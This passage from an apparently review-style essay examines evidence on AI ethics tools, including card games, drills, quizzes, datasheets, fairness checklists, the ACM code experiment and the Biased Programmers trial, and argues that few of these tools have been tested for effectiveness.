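The teams got through only 4 to 13 cards each and never reached the hardest levels, so they didn't see, for example, the questions about political consequences or about communities that have avoided the technology. The workshops therefore tested a small and relatively easy part of the tool.

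One participant, from a team that included both interns and senior staff, said that the game made it "possible for everyone to talk". The researchers also noticed that senior people no longer opened or steered the discussion. Urquhart and Craigon claim a similar benefit for their deck because players divide up the cards, which gives each person something to explain to the others. Neither study measured how long each person spoke or compared the tool with an ordinary meeting. Four of the five Moral-IT groups consisted of colleagues who already worked together, and they may have been used to letting everyone speak.

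Equal turns can also make a discussion shallower. In the language-model version of Judgment Call, students raised a hand and the facilitator program put the speakers in random order. One student thought this helped the group cover many ideas but made it hard to explore any of them, because nobody could interrupt. Someone who spots a flaw in an argument may have to wait while others change the subject.

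### A shared vocabulary

Cards also give people words for problems they might struggle to describe. Three of the Moral-IT groups used the card "privacy in public", each for a different problem. One worried about recordings that capture bystanders, another about misuse of drivers' location data, and the third about a personal digital gift opened in front of strangers. Urquhart and Craigon call such cards "anchors" and prefer them to the anecdotes that participants otherwise relied on, such as the remark that Amazon isn't interested in transparency.

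These examples show that one phrase can help different groups find different problems, but not that people within a group understood each other better. Researchers could test that by asking each member separately what the group had agreed, but none of these studies did. In the survey about the Value-Harm Cards, some designers predicted that the cards would give designers and engineers a common language. However, all the participants were design professionals, and the twelve who used the cards worked alone.

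There is better evidence that participants learn technical vocabulary. In the Value Cards sessions, students explained false positives to each other by talking about defendants. One told their team that the false positive rate covers people who were never going to commit another crime, and another said they now understood everything much better than when they took the quiz.

Elsayed-Ali and colleagues deliberately left words such as "impact" undefined. One team discovered that its members had three or four different meanings in mind, and finding this out could prevent a misunderstanding later. Other players wanted definitions, and one complained that "diversity" was too abstract to discuss without knowing what kind was meant.

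A word can also start a discussion that participants don't resolve. One Moral-IT group was building a camera system that collects certain points of interest but stores no pictures, and wanted to make this clear to users. The members considered showing the data as a container that fills with liquid and drains, but worried that this would be a "parlour trick" that misrepresents how the system works. They agreed that transparency mattered, but not on what would count as an honest explanation.

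### Drills, debates and quizzes

In the Data Ethics Emergency Drill, a role-play that Hanschke and colleagues published in 2024, a data science team responds to an invented ethical emergency set in its own workplace. A lending team, for example, might hear that a newspaper will report tomorrow that its model wrongly refuses good borrowers in one group four times as often as in another. The team would have to decide whether to switch the model off and what to tell applicants. It might discover, before a real emergency, that nobody knows who has the authority to switch the model off.

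Hanschke and colleagues developed the drill in three studies with two data science teams. They reported that practitioners could apply what they had learned to real situations. The result is encouraging, but two teams are too few to show how often other practitioners would do the same.

Seo and colleagues describe So and Kim's card game *AI Ethics Dilemmas*, in which players take on stakeholders' roles in scenarios about AI and compete to give the most persuasive ethical argument. Competition gives players a reason to attack weak points, which the agreeable language-model characters rarely did. It could also reward confidence over accuracy, since a player who invents a convincing statistic might beat one who admits that nobody knows the number.

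The AI Ethics Quiz, by contrast, has right answers. It has four scenarios and 13 questions, each with four answers worth from one point for the "least desirable" to four for the "ideal". *Raising AI Ethics Awareness through an AI Ethics Quiz for Software Practitioners* (Panta, Hoda and McIntosh, 2024) reports a test with 29 employees of an Australian IT company, 18 of whom had no experience of developing AI.

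Each of the two one-hour workshops began with a 20-minute talk on AI ethics. Participants then filled in a questionnaire and took the quiz alone. The group discussed each question before the instructor revealed the ideal answer and explained why the other answers were worse. Finally, participants filled in a second questionnaire.

The average score was 46 out of 52, or 89%, and anything above 75% counts as expert level in the quiz feedback. The scoring is generous, since random answers would average 32.5 points, or 62.5%, which counts as a "very good attempt". The participants clearly did better than chance, but they had just heard a talk on the subject, so their scores don't measure what they knew beforehand or what they learned from the quiz.

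A quiz like this suits clear wrongs, where one answer is better than the rest. It works less well for dilemmas, because whoever labels an answer "ideal" has already decided which value should take priority. The discussion afterwards helps, since participants can dispute the label, but the instructor still has the final word.

### What participants gained

The studies measured different outcomes, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on another. A participant can enjoy a session without learning anything, or learn what a false positive is and still fail to notice a problem at work.

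| Tool | Who tried it | Self-reported benefit | Knowledge | Ethical sensitivity | Quality of argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Cards | 56 students | Rated their understanding of other viewpoints at 5.6 out of 7 | Quiz average rose from 68% to 84% | No measure | Researchers read the proposals, with no earlier ones for comparison |
| Moral-IT deck | 20 technologists | Positive comments | No test | No measure | Researchers analysed the discussions |
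| Responsible & Inclusive Cards | 21 employees | Positive comments and some planned changes | No test | No measure | Researchers analysed the discussions |
| Value-Harm Cards | 30 designers who watched videos, then 12 who used the cards | Rated the toolkit's usefulness at 6.47 out of 7 after the videos | No test | No measure | Researchers counted revisions |
| Judgment Call with language models | 45 students | Positive comments, with complaints about shallow debate | No test | Large rise in students' ratings of themselves | No measure |
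| AI Ethics Quiz | 29 employees | 93% agreed that it improved their awareness | One quiz, after a talk | No measure | No measure |

The best evidence of learning comes from Shen and colleagues. Students took their second quiz a week after the session, and it covered loans instead of reoffending, so they had to apply the metrics to a new subject. But the second quiz may have been easier than the first, and the students were taking a course on AI at the time. Every team had the Model Cards and a discussion, so the study can't separate the effect of the cards from that of an ordinary conversation about the same eight models, or from that of the rest of the course.

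The students also named slightly more metrics as important for tuning an algorithm, an average of 2.8 after the session compared with 2.3 before. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that students recognised more values. It could also mean that they had become less willing to choose between metrics, which a team has to do when it can release only one model. One student, for example, concluded that all the metrics deserved equal priority.

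Panta and colleagues calculate gains by comparing agreement with two different statements, so their figures don't measure change. In the first questionnaire, 72% of participants agreed that they were aware of AI ethics. In the second, 93% agreed that the quiz had improved their awareness. The researchers report the difference as a rise of about 21 percentage points. But someone who started with no awareness and gained a little would agree with the second statement, and so might someone who was already well informed. They calculate gains in understanding and confidence the same way. They acknowledge that the talk may have contributed to the gains and sensibly recommend using it together with the quiz.

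Only Seo and colleagues set out to measure ethical sensitivity. Students rated themselves before and after the game on statements such as "I am aware that product design can unintentionally disadvantage certain groups". Awareness scores rose by 1.43 standard deviations and scores for reasoning about consequences by 1.28, both large changes. But the students had just spent an hour discussing how a product could harm people, so most would naturally agree with that statement more strongly. A better test would give students an unfamiliar product and count the problems they notice without prompting.

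The study also had no control group. Seo and colleagues explain that three students playing without the characters would make a smaller group, and six human players would differ from the characters in many other ways. Either comparison would be imperfect but would still show whether scores rise as much when students simply talk about the lens for an hour.

None of the studies shows that people argued better afterwards. Shen and colleagues searched the transcripts and proposals for signs of learning, which they would probably find in any lively discussion. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues counted revisions, which show that designers changed their minds but not that their new ideas were better. Researchers could test this by asking judges to compare proposals from groups that used the tool and groups that didn't, without telling the judges which were which.

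### The facilitator's influence

A facilitator can affect both what a group concludes and how its members rate the session. Panta and colleagues gave the talk on ethics, ran the discussion and then asked participants whether the quiz had helped. One of the three researchers was also a team leader at the company. The researchers kept the answers anonymous and did not let the team leader see the raw data. These precautions protect participants who fear consequences at work, but participants may still give favorable answers to someone who has just spent an hour teaching them.

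A program can also steer a discussion. In the language-model version of Judgment Call, the facilitator program selects up to ten stakeholders, eight problems and eight solutions to carry forward. During development it left out some ideas and made up others, so the researchers had it check each new idea against a running list. It can still drop an unusual concern when selecting. If it dropped the carer in the fall-detector example, nobody would write her review, and the group might never discuss the conflict over the bathroom camera.

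A group without a facilitator can be slow to notice mistakes that a facilitator could correct in seconds. The Elsayed-Ali team mostly stayed silent while a volunteer from each group dealt the cards. One group of senior researchers thought "phase" meant a phase of the game rather than of their project, and noticed the mistake only at the sixth question.

### Invented stakeholders

In nearly all of these sessions, technologists or students imagined what other people want. Players often imagine the most obvious objection. The carer in the fall-detector example complains about being filmed at work, but a real carer might worry more that her employer will use the footage to time her visits. A team that has heard a moving speech on her behalf may wrongly feel that it has consulted her.

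In the Value Cards study, students spoke for defendants in an exercise about racial gaps in criminal justice, but only two of the 56 students identified as Black, and the cards reduced each group to a single preferred metric. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that such cards can make assumptions look like facts. They argue that their students needed a starting point because they had similar backgrounds and knew little about the courts. They encouraged students to add to the personas, and they suggest involving the affected communities in future versions.

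Critics objected that earlier value sensitive design work favours Western liberal values such as privacy and autonomy, which raises the question of who chooses the topics on the cards. Urquhart and Craigon answer that their cards are only starting points that groups can reject or replace, and their deck includes blank cards for missing topics. Some participants asked for cards on consent and data misuse. But the people who fill in the blanks are still technologists, so the deck will probably keep missing problems that only outsiders would notice.

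Seo and colleagues recommend treating their characters as prompts that students can dispute, not as sources of correct answers. That is a reasonable rule for all invented stakeholders. A product team could use Judgment Call to work out whom it needs to talk to, then ask real carers what is wrong with the invented reviews.

Elsayed-Ali and colleagues found a problem with their cards when they asked two technologists with disabilities to try them. One, who is autistic, skipped a card because it contained two questions, and explained that open-ended questions can be difficult for people on the autism spectrum. The cards still had this problem even though five earlier workshops had led to many changes.

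### After the session

Of the six studies in the table, only the Value Cards study tested learning after a delay, with a second quiz after one week. The others ended within minutes or hours of the session, when participants still remembered the discussion and perhaps felt some goodwill towards the people who ran it. Seo and colleagues note that short-term gains from ethics training often fail to last, and call for longer studies.

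Elsayed-Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether any team acted on its discussion. They add that many players may lack the power to do so, and they want to build the cards into planning meetings, where teams decide what to work on next. But they could have learned something by following up with their five teams. The team in Brazil said it would translate its slides, and they could have sent a short message a month later to ask whether it had.

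## Do checklists, datasheets, codes and reminders change what practitioners notice and build?

A card game takes a team away from its work for an hour or more. Written prompts take less time, and practitioners can use them during a task, such as opening a new dataset or preparing a release. Researchers have also tested some of these prompts in experiments that compared engineers who received one with engineers who did not.

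### What goes into a datasheet

Electronics manufacturers publish a datasheet for every component, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that people who create datasets do the same. Their questions run from the reason for making a dataset to its maintenance. In shortened form, they include:

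- Why did you create the dataset, and who paid for it?
- Is it a sample of something larger? If it isn't representative, why not?
- Does it identify groups, for example by age or gender, and how?
- Who collected the data, and how much did they earn?
- Did the people in the dataset consent, and can they change their minds?

In the breast-screening example, anyone using the health service's archive would have learned from honest answers to the second and third questions that they couldn't use it to measure how well a model works for transgender patients.

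Gebru and colleagues wrote their datasheet questions for both the creators and the users of datasets. They say creators should read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. Users need the answers to decide whether a dataset suits their task. The questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers, and Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the process because creators would then skip the reflection. A language model can now draft a plausible datasheet from a table in seconds, but it can't tell from the table who is missing because they were never invited.

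A datasheet also depends on its writer's honesty. A company that copied photographs without permission, for example, has reason to be vague about consent. Gebru and colleagues do not present a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

### A checklist written with the people who would use it

Datasheets cover the data, while a fairness checklist can cover a whole project. By 2020 several organisations had published such checklists, mostly made up of yes-or-no questions and written with little input from practitioners. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) thought it was a mistake to involve practitioners so little, because pilots and surgeons had misused or ignored checklists that other people wrote for them. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, they designed a checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies,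 mainly product managers, engineers and designers.

The researchers began with 14 interviews about how people dealt with fairness problems and what they would want from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues wrote a first draft. In the first round of workshops, 19 participants put notes on items they wanted to change and coloured dots on items that would be especially easy or hard to carry out. The researchers then revised the draft and drew storyboards of good and bad ways a company might introduce the checklist. In a second round, 21 participants reviewed the revised draft and the storyboards.

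Participants insisted that the checklist had to fit the way they already worked, so the researchers arranged it by stage of development and tied each stage to meetings where teams already pause. The table gives examples from the final version, Madaio et al.'s *AI Fairness Checklist*.

| Stage | When to use it | Example of what the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Meetings that approve new products | Consider whether the system should exist and whether it should use AI |
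| Define | Design reviews | Choose fairness criteria and decide how far the system may depart from them |
| Prototype | Go/no-go discussions | Weigh the fairness criteria against performance and against each other |
| Build | Reviews before shipping | Repeat the fairness tests on the version meant for release |
| Launch | Final review before launch | Agree on how to decide when to shut the system down |
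| Evolve | Regular product reviews | Look for affected groups that nobody had expected |

At almost every stage, a team that finds a possible harm is instructed to revise the system, or to write down why it can't and consider abandoning the project. This gives an outsider something to inspect, which Domínguez Hernández and Galanos's proposed audit of reasons lacked.

At Upstart, the checklist would have raised the disputed question early. Before it had any candidate models, the company would have written down how large an approval gap it would accept, and at the prototype stage it would have weighed that gap against accuracy. But the checklist sets no thresholds, so a lender could write "no loss of accuracy is acceptable" and still complete the item properly. Several participants had worried about thresholds, and one pointed out that teams can easily game an item that requires a certain number.

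Participants expected it to be especially hard to ask affected people for their views and to monitor fairness after release, but the researchers kept both kinds of item. Asking affected people would also make up for the invented stakeholders in the card games.

Any general checklist also leaves a team to work out what "harm" or "stakeholder" means for its own product. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues later studied how practitioners adapt a fairness checklist to their own work, because general-purpose material can be too vague to use.

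### Box-ticking, and the right to ask

Critics worry that a team that completes a checklist will believe its system is fair. One participant in the Madaio study had seen this with software security, where people ticked everything off and assumed they were safe when they "were not good". Another suspected that "highly procedural processes" produce "really procedural understandings of fairness".

Even simple checklists can fail in this way. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that pilots missed critical actions because they skipped or combined items they thought another check already covered. Those items at least had correct answers, since a wing flap is either in position or not, but there is no correct answer to how many extra defaults a lender should accept to avoid refusing one good borrower.

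Madaio and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They consider structural engineering a better model than aviation, because structural engineers use checklists to confirm that the right people have met and discussed the risks. They admit there has been little research on whether those checklists work.

The study's main argument for checklists is that they make it easier for people to raise concerns. At the companies studied, fairness work depended on a few committed individuals, some of whom feared for their careers. One said that no checkpoint existed where "someone's supposed to say something", which left the job to whoever was willing to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". If a checklist already puts fairness on the agenda, a junior designer can raise it without appearing to accuse anyone. After hospitals introduced surgical checklists, nurses reported that they felt more able to raise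 safety concerns and that surgeons were more likely to listen.

A participant described the same thing happening with accessibility, which means making software usable by disabled people. Once the company had a checklist, it no longer mattered if only one person asked for a review. Teams still released products with known accessibility problems at first, but later began to hold such products back.

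The objection and the defence can both be right, since the same checklist can protect a junior engineer at one company and a careless manager at another. The study can't show which is more common, because it recorded what participants hoped or feared a checklist would do and didn't compare teams that used it with teams that didn't. Researchers could test the defence fairly easily by counting how many concerns people raise in design reviews with and without the checklist, and how many come from junior staff.

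### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Datasheets have had a more direct test. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked engineers to think aloud while working on a face recognition problem with an unfamiliar dataset, which had ethical problems that Boyd had planned for. Some participants (11 of 23 in the 2021 journal version) also got a datasheet covering everything from the reasons for creating the dataset to its maintenance.

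Boyd studied ethical sensitivity, an engineer's tendency to notice, analyse and act on the parts of their work that affect society. It has three components. Recognition is noticing that something may be wrong, for example that the people in the photographs may not have agreed to this use. Particularisation is working out the details, such as who the people are, what they agreed to and what other data exists. Judgment is deciding what to do, which could mean using the photographs, looking for others or refusing the task.

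Participants with the datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and mentioned them more often. They also relied on it heavily to work out the details, which makes sense because a photograph doesn't show whether its subject gave permission. Participants without it had to guess or look elsewhere.

The evidence that datasheets change what engineers do is weaker. Boyd concludes that datasheets help engineers "notice and understand" ethical issues, in the words of the chapter title, but not that they lead to better decisions. Boyd then designed a separate digital guide to help engineers move from understanding a problem to choosing a response, which suggests that a datasheet alone gives limited help with that step.

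The study was small, and engineers thinking aloud to a researcher may voice doubts they would ignore in their normal work. Both groups thought aloud, though, so this can't easily explain the difference between them. A bigger problem for applying the result at work is that these engineers had a complete datasheet, while many real datasets come with none or with one that omits the awkward parts.

### A code of ethics and eleven decisions

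Unlike a datasheet, which gives an engineer facts about one dataset, a professional code gives principles for every project. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) revised its code in 2018 for the first time since 1992 and intended it as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code influences those decisions.

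The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer, then responded to 11 short cases. Most of the cases came from a website where programmers ask each other for advice, and the rest came from an earlier experiment with business students. The researchers generally preferred cases that had divided people in a pilot, because people can answer easy cases without a code.

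The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They told one group that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the other group that it was based on the ACM code, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text. For each case, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One case resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had the code (43%) said they would build such software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not have it (38%). Among students, the figures were 5 of 29 (17%) and 7 of 34 (21%).

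With about 50 professionals in each group, the study may have been too small to detect an effect of the code. The result for the emissions case is compatible with anything from a 13-point fall in willingness to cheat to a 24-point rise. A large benefit across many decisions looks unlikely, though, since none of the 22 comparisons showed one.

In addition, the study compared the code with a general statement that the company valued ethics, which may have influenced the control group too. The researchers asked only what people would do. In early interviews, they had found that software researchers could not always remember ethical decisions from their own work and might not want to discuss them face to face.

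Participants may have ignored the code because they already agreed with it. Of the 105 professionals, 100 thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for an organisation's success. Telling them to act ethically would give them little new information, whereas the engineers in Boyd's study learned specific facts they couldn't see in the images.

Research on codes in other fields is more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. They also cite a 1996 study by Susan Harrington, which found that codes did little to stop staff misusing computers and that people's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. The ACM result is therefore a reason to doubt the effect of reading a code once and then answering questions, but it is weaker evidence about codes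 that an employer enforces.

The experiment also produced a more promising finding. The researchers asked students afterwards whether any case reminded them of the news, and 19 mentioned Dieselgate. None of the 19 had agreed to build the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may decide better if they can connect their choice to a famous scandal.

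Students weren't randomly assigned to hear about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics. Only one professional mentioned it, so the researchers couldn't check the pattern in that group. They could settle the question by showing the story to a random half of the participants. The answer would also matter to teachers who use the AI Incident Database hoping that reading about past failures will change later decisions.

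### Four hundred engineers and one prediction task

Neither experiment examined a finished model. In *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), about 400 engineers each built one. Most were taking a machine learning course at a research university and did the task as graded homework. Another 60 were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average. Everyone had to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. The data came from an international OECD survey of adult skills.

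The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups.

| Group | Training data | Extra material |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Biased | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Reminder and guidance | Biased | The reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on correcting unrepresentative data |

The bias came from the choice of people in the training data. The trial plan in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019) describes a "dataset of convenience" of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. A model trained on it could underestimate how well women do. Each engineer then predicted scores for 20,000 new people from a representative sample, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real results.

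Engineers earned grades or prizes for accuracy on this representative group, so correcting the bias also benefited them. Unlike Upstart, they had to give up only time, so the trial tested prompts under favourable conditions.

In another test, the researchers entered some candidates twice and changed only their gender, a method that Tamkin and colleagues later applied to Claude 2. If a model predicted 270 for a man and 255 for an otherwise identical woman, the 15-point difference was due to gender alone. Tests with job applications usually have to signal gender through a first name, but these models received it directly as an input. Comparing predictions with real scores can reveal bias that this method misses, because it shows whether predictions for women are too low overall.

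Better data did the most to reduce bias. About a third of the benefit came from engineers working more hours and responding more strongly to rewards. Cowgill and colleagues attribute this to good data making each extra hour of work more productive. A company that pays for a representative dataset may therefore also get more careful work from its engineers.

### Why a reminder can improve accuracy and leave the bias

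The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance (how widely predictions scatter around their own average) rather than bias (error that consistently goes in one direction).

Suppose a woman's true score is 260, and four engineers in each group build a model that predicts it. The numbers here are invented.

| Group | Four predictions | Average | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
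|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data | 230, 240, 250, 260 | 245 | −15 | 125 | 350 |
| Biased data and a reminder | 240, 245, 245, 250 | 245 | −15 | 12.5 | 237.5 |
| Better data | 245, 255, 265, 275 | 260 | 0 | 125 | 125 |

The bias is the average prediction minus the true score. The variance is the average of the squared distances between each prediction and the average prediction. The mean squared error is the average of the squared distances between each prediction and the true score, and it always equals the bias squared plus the variance. In the first row, that is 225 + 125 = 350.

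The reminder in this example cuts the models' error by about a third, but their predictions for the woman are still 15 points too low on average. It could even reduce her chance of an interview. If an employer interviews everyone with a predicted score of at least 250, she would be interviewed under two of the four models in the first row, one in the second row, and three with better data. A manager who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the reminder had worked.

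The engineers may have responded to the reminder by taking more care in general, for example by testing their models on data they had held back. That would remove careless mistakes and make the models more alike. But it wouldn't reveal the bias, because data held back from a biased sample have the same bias.

### Guidance that most engineers did not follow

An engineer can correct an unrepresentative sample by reweighting it. Suppose half of all women score above a certain level, but only one in five women in the training data do. Counting each of these high scorers 2.5 times and each of the other women 0.625 times restores the even split. The arithmetic is easy, but the engineer has to realise that high-scoring women are missing and find their true share from another source, because the biased data don't contain it.

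The guidance paper explained methods for this kind of problem. Engineers who understood it reduced bias, but most of those given the paper did not follow its advice, and the group as a whole built worse models than the group that had only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had written in their plan that programmers might misunderstand the techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly.

The success of the engineers who understood the guidance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers randomly assigned who received the paper, not who understood it. Those engineers may have been more skilled to begin with. Comparing the two whole groups avoids this problem, and it suggests that a company shouldn't expect better models just from sending everyone a technical document, even a short one in plain language. The company might do better to have one specialist apply the correction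 and give everyone else the corrected data.

In the same trial, Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. This casts doubt on the idea that biased programmers are the main cause of biased models. The makeup of a team still mattered, because different men's models tended to make the same mistakes. Averaging a man's model with a woman's cancelled out more of the errors and gave better predictions.

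Cowgill and colleagues' summary describes these results in words and gives no effect sizes, so a manager can't use it to work out how much bias a better dataset would remove for the money. Most of the engineers had little work experience, although 31% of those on the course had already worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The trial took place in 2019, when people wrote this kind of code themselves. An engineer might now give the whole task to an AI coding tool, and adding the same reminder to the tool's instructions could have quite a different effect.

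### Mistakes that give the expected answer

A reminder only helps if people then look in the right place, and their expectations affect whether they look at all. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested the effect of expectations on applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. The applicants completed a coding task in which a simple error was easy to make. The researchers randomly varied whether the error led to an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were more likely to catch the error when the result was unexpected.

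The applicants were not building machine learning models, but the finding may help explain why a general reminder did so little about bias in Cowgill's trial. An engineer may see no reason to investigate a model that gives women low mathematics scores, because many people expect that result, but would probably take a second look at a model that predicted unusually high scores for women.

This gives checklists an advantage that the criticism of box-ticking overlooks. A team that must compare its predictions with real results for every group doesn't have to notice something odd before it checks. The comparison would still need representative data, because a biased sample could again produce the answer everyone expected.

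## How strong is the evidence that these tools work?

The studies of the ACM code, the datasheet and the bias reminder compared people who had the material with people who didn't. Few other tools have been tested this way. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined how researchers and companies evaluate such tools. Most evaluations tested whether people could use a tool, not whether using it changed anything.

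### Usability and effectiveness

Usability is how easily a tool's intended users can use it, and effectiveness is how far using it causes the change its makers want. A datasheet is usable if a data scientist can fill it in without help, and effective if fewer teams then train models on unsuitable data. A team could complete a datasheet in twenty minutes and file it where nobody looks, so a usable tool isn't necessarily effective. Berman and colleagues also distinguish efficacy, which is whether a tool can work under ideal conditions, such as a laboratory.

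The researchers searched for tools in late 2022 and found 243. They removed 98, mostly because these were bare formulas, general principles or ideas that nobody could use directly. From the remaining 145 they chose 27 that varied in type, maker and stage of development, including ten software toolkits and five workshop guides. They then read 37 publications about those 27 tools.

Nine of the publications reported workshops, seven gave worked examples, and three relied on the developers' experience with their tool. The listed methods include no controlled trial. Only four discussed effectiveness directly, and two of these looked at a tool's "initial effectiveness", one in a classroom and the other in pilot workshops.

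Because the researchers chose the 27 tools for variety, these counts don't show how common each method is among all tools. Companies may also have run tests they never published. But anyone deciding whether to adopt a tool can use only the published evidence.

### Existing habits, single users and familiar data

Many evaluations checked whether a tool suited the way practitioners already work. Developers wanted people to adopt their tools quickly, write little or no code, and try features without reading the documentation. Designing for this makes adoption more likely, but these tools are often meant to change how practitioners work. A one-click fairness report might rate higher in such an evaluation than a worksheet that makes a team stop and ask who is missing from the data, even if the worksheet prevented more harm.

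Evaluations also tended to study one person using one tool, although teams build most AI systems. In one study, participants played the decision-maker for a team and reviewed an analysis that a supposed colleague had prepared. They did not have to deal with colleagues who disagreed or managers who refused them time to fix the problems they found.

Researchers often called their tasks "real world" because the data were real, but they relied heavily on a few public datasets, such as COMPAS and the 1994 US census. A practitioner who has seen the COMPAS data in a tutorial already knows to check it for racial gaps, so a study that uses it provides little evidence of what the same person would notice in unfamiliar data. Participants often came from the researchers' own contacts, and in four publications they came only from the company where the researchers worked. People who volunteer for such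 studies may care more about ethics than colleagues who don't, which would make a tool look better than it is.

### Interviews, workshops and two experiments

A larger review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), found a similar shortage of experiments among 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025.

| Method | Studies | Average number of participants |
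|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work | 3 | Not reported |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Not reported |

Many of these studies aimed to describe practitioners' problems, and interviews suit that purpose. The review also excluded research without industry practitioners, such as experiments that used only students. Still, practitioners report using these tools increasingly often, and two experiments provide little evidence of what that use achieves.

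### What a study could measure

Researchers could measure four kinds of outcome, which roughly follow the steps from noticing a problem to building a better system.

| Outcome | Possible measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Problems noticed | Plant a problem in a dataset and count who mentions it without prompting | Covers only problems the researchers thought of, and people who know the study is about ethics look harder |
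| Quality of justification | Have independent raters score written reasons | Rewards fluent writers, who may not act on their reasons |
| Choices in a realistic task | Ask for a decision or a working model | Participants don't face the costs they would face at work |
| Properties of the finished system | Compare error rates between groups, or count complaints after release | Depends on many things besides the tool, and someone has to choose the metric |

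Berman and colleagues recommend that developers first write down a theory of change, a chain of "if" statements leading from the tool to its goal. For a datasheet, the chain might be that if creators record a dataset's limits, and if practitioners read them before choosing data, then practitioners will use the dataset only for suitable tasks. Ideally, researchers would test every link.

Suppose, for example, that 80% of creators describe a dataset's limits properly in its datasheet, 50% of practitioners read the description, and 40% of those who read a warning change their plans. The datasheet would then prevent 16% of unsuitable uses (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4). A study that checked only whether creators described the limits properly would report an 80% success rate.

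### Tests of ethical sensitivity and moral reasoning

The easiest way to measure ethical sensitivity is to ask people about themselves, as Seo and colleagues did with their online game. They checked their questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to different questions on a scale correlate. Researchers usually accept anything above 0.7, and the two parts of this questionnaire scored 0.71 and 0.81. But these scores don't show that the questionnaire measures ethical sensitivity, because questions that measured only confidence could pass the same check.

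*Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) presents a broader questionnaire for computing students. It covers whether they would promote ethical practice at work despite resistance, and whether they think employers respond when staff raise concerns. The second question is useful because people who notice a problem may keep quiet if they expect to be ignored. To answer the first, students have to predict how they would act in jobs that many of them have never had.

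*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) also compares students' scores with the ethics courses they had taken. This comparison can't show that the courses raised anyone's score, since students who already care about ethics may choose more of them. Self-ratings can even fall when training works. A programmer who has never heard of proxies may feel well informed about bias, then feel less so after learning how a postcode can stand in for race.

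Open questions avoid some of these problems. *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics* (2024) used short cases about robots in disasters and analysed the answers qualitatively. People answering in their own words can raise concerns that a questionnaire left out. But researchers have to interpret every answer, and a student who spots a problem with a rescue robot may still miss one in loan data. Boyd's method of watching engineers work with a flawed dataset is closer to their real work, but it takes so long that large samples are expensive.

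The standard test of moral reasoning is the Defining Issues Test, now in its second version (DIT-2). As described in *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education*, people read five invented dilemmas and, for each one, rate and rank 12 issues by importance. Their scores show how much they rely on personal interests, on maintaining laws and norms, or on moral ideals ("postconventional" reasoning).

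*To kill or not to kill*, a systematic review of tests of moral decision-making, found that versions of this test were the most widely used and had ample evidence of reliability. But the test is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages, so it is less useful for comparing people who reason maturely but disagree. Someone who judges actions by their consequences and someone who puts duties first could get the same high score, as could the two sides in the Upstart dispute.

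Cimino, Streiner and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing First-Year Engineering Student Conceptions of Ethical Decision-Making*, gave the DIT-2 to 440 engineering students. Another 425 took the Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument, a similar test about engineering project teams that researchers are still validating. Some students also drew a map of the ideas they connected with ethical decision-making. Overall map scores barely correlated with test scores, both among the 54 students with a map and a DIT-2 score and among the 65 with a map and an engineering score. A workshop could therefore teach people many ethical concepts without raising their scores on either test.

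Two of the same researchers had earlier found no significant change in either test after a semester of ethics teaching. The teaching may have failed, or the tests may be too coarse to detect what it achieved. There was also some evidence that first-year students' scores fall temporarily after ethics teaching, perhaps because they are learning to apply professional codes and the tests score this as following norms. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* cites one study in which DIT-2 scores rose modestly after students watched a video case, and another that found no significant difference.

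Cimino and colleagues add that both tests measure what people think when they have time to consider an imaginary problem. At work, people often decide quickly, with incomplete information and something to lose. So a high score is weak evidence that an engineer would delay a release over a biased model.

### Scoring an argument when nobody agrees on the answer

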